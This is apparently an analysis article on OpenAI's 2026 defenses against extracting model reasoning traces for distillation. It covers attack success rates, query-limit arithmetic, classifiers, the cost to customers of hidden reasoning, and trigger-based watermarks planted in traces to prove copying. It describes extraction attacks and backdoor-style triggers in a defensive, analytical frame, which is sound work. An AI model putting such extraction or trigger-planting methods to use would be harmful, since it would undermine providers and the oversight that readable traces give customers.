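日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) describes the first row as an average over internal tests. The second row comes from DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news summary that also puts the number of attacking models at six. An average can hide one method that works better than the rest. If all six models counted equally, for example, five could have failed completely while the sixth succeeded 1.2% of the time.

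*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes two of the changes. Classifiers now check what the model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning, and if someone edits an earlier message, the interface discards the reasoning that followed it. OpenAI also trained the newer model to resist extraction. The comparison is between two whole systems, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

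An attacker can make up for a low success rate by making more attempts. A query limit then becomes a serious obstacle, although it hardly slows an attacker whose attempts often succeed. Suppose each successful attempt yields one trace, the test rates hold in practice, and 15,000 accounts (as many as in the July campaign) can each make 100 attempts a day. At a 54% success rate, they would collect about 800,000 traces in a day. At 0.2%, collecting that many would take 400 million attempts, or about nine months.

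Neither company's figures measure what a rival can still learn from final answers and summaries. In OpenAI's comparison on programming and defensive security, student models trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries. This supports hiding the traces, but the students trained on summaries may still have learned something. The safeguards also don't address other uses that worry Anthropic and its competitors, such as having a model grade a rival's answers or clean up a rival's training data, because those tasks need only the visible output.

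### Customers who want to see the reasoning

The false alarm rate doesn't measure the harm of hiding a model's reasoning, because hiding it affects every customer. O'Shei objects that users pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them when a model carries out long tasks on its own. A trace doesn't always accurately describe what the model is doing, but it is often the first sign that something is going wrong. If a model has misunderstood an instruction and is about to delete the wrong files, a customer who can read the trace may have time to stop it, rather than finding out after the files are deleted.

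A summary of the model's reasoning is a compromise, but it may leave out a remark that would have alerted the reader to a problem. The provider can still monitor the full trace, but the customer has to trust the provider to notice and report problems. Some customers may reasonably prefer an open model whose reasoning they can read, even if it is less capable.

Discarding reasoning after an edit has a smaller cost of the same kind. Developers sometimes edit earlier messages for ordinary reasons, such as correcting a mistake or shortening a long conversation. The model then loses its previous reasoning and may have to work through the problem again at the developer's expense.

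### Watermarks as evidence

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's answers that a student model picks up in training. It doesn't make copying harder, but it lets the provider show later that the student learned from its model. In the version by Ma and colleagues, the rewriter adds an association between a trigger and a target to the reasoning traces. The provider then queries a suspected copy with the trigger and checks whether it responds with the target. The researchers report needing only a few queries and having essentially no false alarms.

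Suppose an unrelated model would give the target response by chance once in 100 attempts. If a suspected copy gives it in all of five independent attempts, the probability that an unrelated model would do the same is $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion. Earlier watermarks mostly relied on slight shifts in how often a model used certain tokens. Ma and colleagues point out that those methods wrongly flag some models that were not copied, so a real thief can more plausibly deny copying.

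Such evidence would have helped in the disputes of 2026, when the providers had logs of the queries but little public proof of how the answers were used. But the provider must have added the watermark before the attacker collected the answers, and it needs access to the suspected model. If the provider hides its reasoning traces, it must put the watermark in the text users see. A watermark also shows where the training data came from but not who collected them. A company that bought transcripts from a data vendor, or gathered them from public web pages without knowing their origin, could have the same pattern in its model as one that ran thousands of fraudulent accounts.
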